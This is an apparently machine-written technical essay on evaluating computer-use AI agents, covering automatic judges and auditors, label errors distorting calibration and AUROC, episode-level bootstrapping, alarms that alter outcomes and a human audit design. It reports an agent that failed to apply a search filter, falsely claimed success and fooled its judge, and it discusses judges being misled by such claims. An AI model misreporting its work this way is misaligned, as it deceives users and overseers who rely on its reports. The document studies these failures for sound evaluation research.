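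People can recognise an unexpected route to the goal, but labelling takes them a long time and they sometimes disagree. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours labelling and reviewing 1,128 episodes, or roughly 43 minutes each. Three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action, but all three agreed on only 75% of the episodes. Senior reviewers decided the rest, and the team discarded 109 episodes with quality problems.

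### Auditors that see only the final screen

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five vision-language models as auditors of computer-use agents on three benchmarks covering macOS, Windows and Linux. Each auditor sees the instruction and the final screenshot, decides whether the agent completed the task, and gives a probability of success. The table gives each auditor's accuracy, followed by its Brier score.

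| Auditor | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91, 0.058 | 0.71, 0.091 | 0.77, 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.89, 0.063 | 0.75, 0.099 | 0.79, 0.081 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.87, 0.105 | 0.68, 0.167 | 0.73, 0.141 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 0.85, 0.097 | 0.69, 0.142 | 0.72, 0.118 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.82, 0.112 | 0.66, 0.159 | 0.68, 0.134 |

All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. The paper also doesn't give the agents' success rates, so it's unclear how much better the auditors did than a rule that always outputs "not done".

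The Brier scores look too good for these accuracies. If GPT-4o's verdict is "done" whenever its probability is above 0.5, each wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.25. It was wrong on 29% of the Windows tasks. For its Brier score to be 0.091, its confidence in those wrong verdicts could average no more than 56%, even if it was completely certain of every correct one. It would be unusual for confidence to separate right and wrong verdicts so well. The paper doesn't state the threshold, so the auditors may instead have used a different one.

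Sumyk and Kosovan measure agreement between auditors with Cohen's *κ*,

*κ* = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of tasks on which two auditors agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. GPT-4o and Claude had a *κ* of 0.76 on macOSWorld, 0.66 on Windows Agent Arena and 0.71 on OSWorld. The other pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.69.

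The OSWorld figure suggests that the two auditors usually contradicted the benchmark's labels on the same tasks. If each marked half the tasks as done, a *κ* of 0.71 means they agreed on about 85% of tasks. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed on only 66% if their errors were independent. Both must therefore have contradicted the label on about 15% of tasks, which is most of the 21% to 23% counted as errors for each auditor.

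The study can't show whether the auditors or the benchmarks' labels were right on those tasks, because it treats the labels as the truth. The final screenshots may have misled both auditors, or the script may have rejected a valid result.

### Judges that also read the agent's text

Sun and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels. They tested 27 vision-language models as judges on 1,019 episodes (440 of them successful) from web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android tasks. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions from the whole episode.

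The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was 89.7% accurate. On 284 harder episodes, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, which a judge could match by labelling every episode "fail". Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one.

The agent's text influenced the verdicts much more than the screenshots did. Removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing the number of screenshots made little difference. This reliance on text makes judges vulnerable to false claims. Lù and colleagues describe an episode in which an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

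Judges also make mistakes about side effects. In the same study, experts agreed with only about 7% of GPT-4o mini's reports of harmful side effects.

A better-designed judge can avoid many of these errors. Rosset and colleagues write the success criteria before the judge sees the episode, then search the whole record for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. They report false-positive rates of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges, though only on web tasks.

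### What wrong labels do to calibration

Let *a* be the share of failures that a judge accepts and *b* the share of successes that it rejects. If the true success rate is *p*, the recorded rate is

*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

If a judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, the measured success rate is 0.20 + 0.75*p*, where *p* is the true rate. A true rate of 0.6 is measured as 0.65, and a true rate of 0.2 as 0.35. A perfectly calibrated agent therefore looks underconfident by 5 points on the easier tasks and by 15 on the harder ones. The error is larger on the harder tasks because they produce more failures for the judge to accept by mistake. An agent that states 0.35 confidence on the harder tasks is overconfident by 15 points but looks perfectly calibrated.

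Labelling errors make the recorded success rate too low, rather than too high, when the true rate is above 0.8. A task that always succeeds has a recorded rate of 0.95, so an agent that is correctly certain of success looks overconfident.

Real judges vary widely. The table applies the formula to error rates from Sun and colleagues.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | 0.6 becomes | 0.2 becomes |
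|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20.8% | 4.5% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Kimi-K2.5, harder episodes | 57.9% | 16.3% | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Kimi-K2.5 nearly matches the hypothetical judge. With GPT-5.2, a strict judge, a calibrated agent would look overconfident by 13 percentage points on tasks with a true success rate of 0.6.

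More episodes don't reduce this error, unlike the chance error in ECE. If *a* and *b* are known, the true rate can be recovered as

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

but this also magnifies chance variation in *q*. The divisor is 0.75 for the invented judge, and 0.26 for Kimi-K2.5 on the harder episodes, where the correction would multiply chance variation by almost four.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same at every confidence level, which is probably not true. Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's scripts and found that the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 in episodes longer than 16 steps. Some of those false positives may be successes that the scripts wrongly rejected.

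### How shared errors can inflate AUROC

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect of wrong labels on AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to confidence once the true outcome is known, their result simplifies to

AUROC<sub>recorded</sub> − 0.5 = (*π* + *ν* − 1) × (AUROC<sub>true</sub> − 0.5)

where *π* is the share of accepted episodes that truly succeeded and *ν* is the share of rejected episodes that truly failed. Random label errors therefore pull AUROC towards 0.5.

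Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a true success rate of 0.6 and the other half 0.2, and the agent states those probabilities. Its true ECE is 0 and its true AUROC is 0.71. With the invented judge, *π* is 0.76 and *ν* is 0.96, so the recorded ECE is 0.10 and the recorded AUROC is 0.65. Even an agent that predicted every outcome correctly would have a recorded AUROC of only 0.86.

The opposite can happen when the same evidence misleads the agent and the judge. For example, an agent completes 100 of 200 tasks. Its confidence is uninformative because it states 0.9 for half of its successes and half of its failures, and 0.5 for the rest. The judge makes errors at the same rates as before, but all 20 failures it accepts have a confidence of 0.9, and all five successes it rejects have a confidence of 0.5.

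| Outcome | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 50 | 50 |
| True failures | 50 | 50 |
| Recorded successes | 70 | 45 |
| Recorded failures | 30 | 55 |

The true AUROC is 0.5, but the recorded AUROC is 0.63. Calibration also looks better than it is, because when the agent states 0.9 confidence it succeeds half the time, but the recorded success rate is 70%. This makes its overconfidence appear to be 20 percentage points instead of 40.

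A false claim of success could cause this pattern, because an agent that treats its own claim as true will be confident, and a judge that is given the claim may accept it. Using one model as both agent and judge could make the problem worse, and Santilli and colleagues give a similar warning about text-only question answering. But in WebArena the GPT-4o judge overstated GPT-4o's success rate by 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19, so a judge doesn't always overstate its own model's success rate the most.

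Changing to a judge from another company may not help much either. Sun and colleagues found that agreement between judges averaged *κ* = 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families. A majority vote of three top judges was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge. Hiding the agent's thoughts but keeping its actions looks more promising. This removes much of the text in which the agent claims success, and it lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

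Shared errors can also come from answer length. In text-only experiments, Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods using seven ways of judging answers. Some word-overlap measures favoured short answers, and some confidence methods also gave them higher confidence. Answer length alone, used as the confidence signal, did well with those measures but came last when a language model judged the answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers can improve a favoured method's ranking by choosing a correctness measure that suits it.

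For long computer tasks, length could instead make the recorded AUROC too low. If an agent's confidence falls during a long episode while the judge becomes more likely to accept a failure, most of the failures wrongly counted as successes will have low confidence.

### Many steps, one label

One wrong label on the expense claim would affect all 493 confidence values. Even with correct labels, error bars computed over steps are too narrow, as Hathidara warns. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 episodes, each 25 steps long, treating the 500 steps as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 0.022. But there are only 20 independent outcomes, so the standard error should be √(0.25/20), or 0.112, which is five times as large.

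A bootstrap gives a more realistic interval if it resamples whole episodes. The researcher draws 20 episodes at random, allowing repeats, keeps every step of each, and recalculates the ECE or AUROC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval. Resampling whole episodes also accounts for correlation between steps in the same episode.

With several attempts at each task, the researcher should resample tasks and keep all the attempts at each. If *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* the correlation between outcomes at the same task, *n* attempts are worth about

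*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for estimating a success rate. At a correlation of 0.5, 290 attempts at 29 tasks are worth only about 53. When comparing two agents on the same tasks, each repetition should use the same drawn tasks for both.

### Alarms that change the outcome

*E-valuator* (2025) defines a false alarm as one raised in an episode that would have succeeded. If the alarm stops the agent, nobody learns whether the episode would have succeeded.

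Suppose an agent would succeed in 60 of 100 episodes if left alone. An alarm goes off in 30 of the 40 episodes that would fail and 10 of the 60 that would succeed. The table shows how the alarm's score depends on what happens after it goes off. In the last row, a person helps when the alarm goes off, and 36 of those 40 episodes succeed.

| When the alarm goes off | Successes | Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
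|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries on | 60 | 75% | 17% |
| The agent stops, counted as a failure | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| A person helps | 86 | 29% | 42% |

An alarm that stops the agent looks perfect on successes, even though stopping prevented ten of them. If the agent gets help instead, the alarm looks worse than chance, but the help led to 26 more successes. Help also distorts measured calibration, because an agent that correctly states a 30% chance of success without help will look underconfident if it then gets help.

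The simplest solution is to record the alarms without acting on them, preferably in a simulator or a copy of the user's files. If that is impractical, researchers can let a random quarter of the episodes with alarms continue and count each of these episodes four times. This compensates for the missing outcomes on average, but the confidence interval is wider because there are fewer labels. Sampling in this way is suitable only where letting a failing agent continue does no serious harm.

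### An audit that could settle a dispute

If a script-based evaluation finds an agent overconfident and one using an automatic judge finds it underconfident, researchers should first apply both methods to the same episodes. Human reviewers should then check every episode where the labels differ. They should also check a random sample of those where the labels agree, because the script and the judge can both be wrong. Each episode in that sample should be weighted more heavily in the results, since it also represents episodes that nobody reviewed.

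Reviewers need a written definition of success that covers side effects, partial results and answers the agent gives from memory. They should be able to inspect the final files and records as well as the screenshots, but they shouldn't see the agent's confidence, its claims of success or the existing labels. At least two people should review each episode independently, and they should be able to mark it as unclear.

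The audit should estimate *a* and *b* separately for high- and low-confidence episodes, and for short and long ones. If the error rates vary with confidence, the random-error formula for AUROC doesn't apply, and the researchers should recalculate their results from the reviewed labels. Estimating a false-acceptance rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 failed episodes, which would take around 175 hours at the pace of Sun and colleagues.

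When it is unclear whether some episodes succeeded, evaluators should calculate calibration twice, counting those episodes first as successes and then as failures. If the agent looks underconfident in the first calculation and overconfident in the second, the original evaluations define success differently, and more accurate labelling won't reconcile them. If the agent looks underconfident in both or overconfident in both, at least one of the original sets of labels was misleading.
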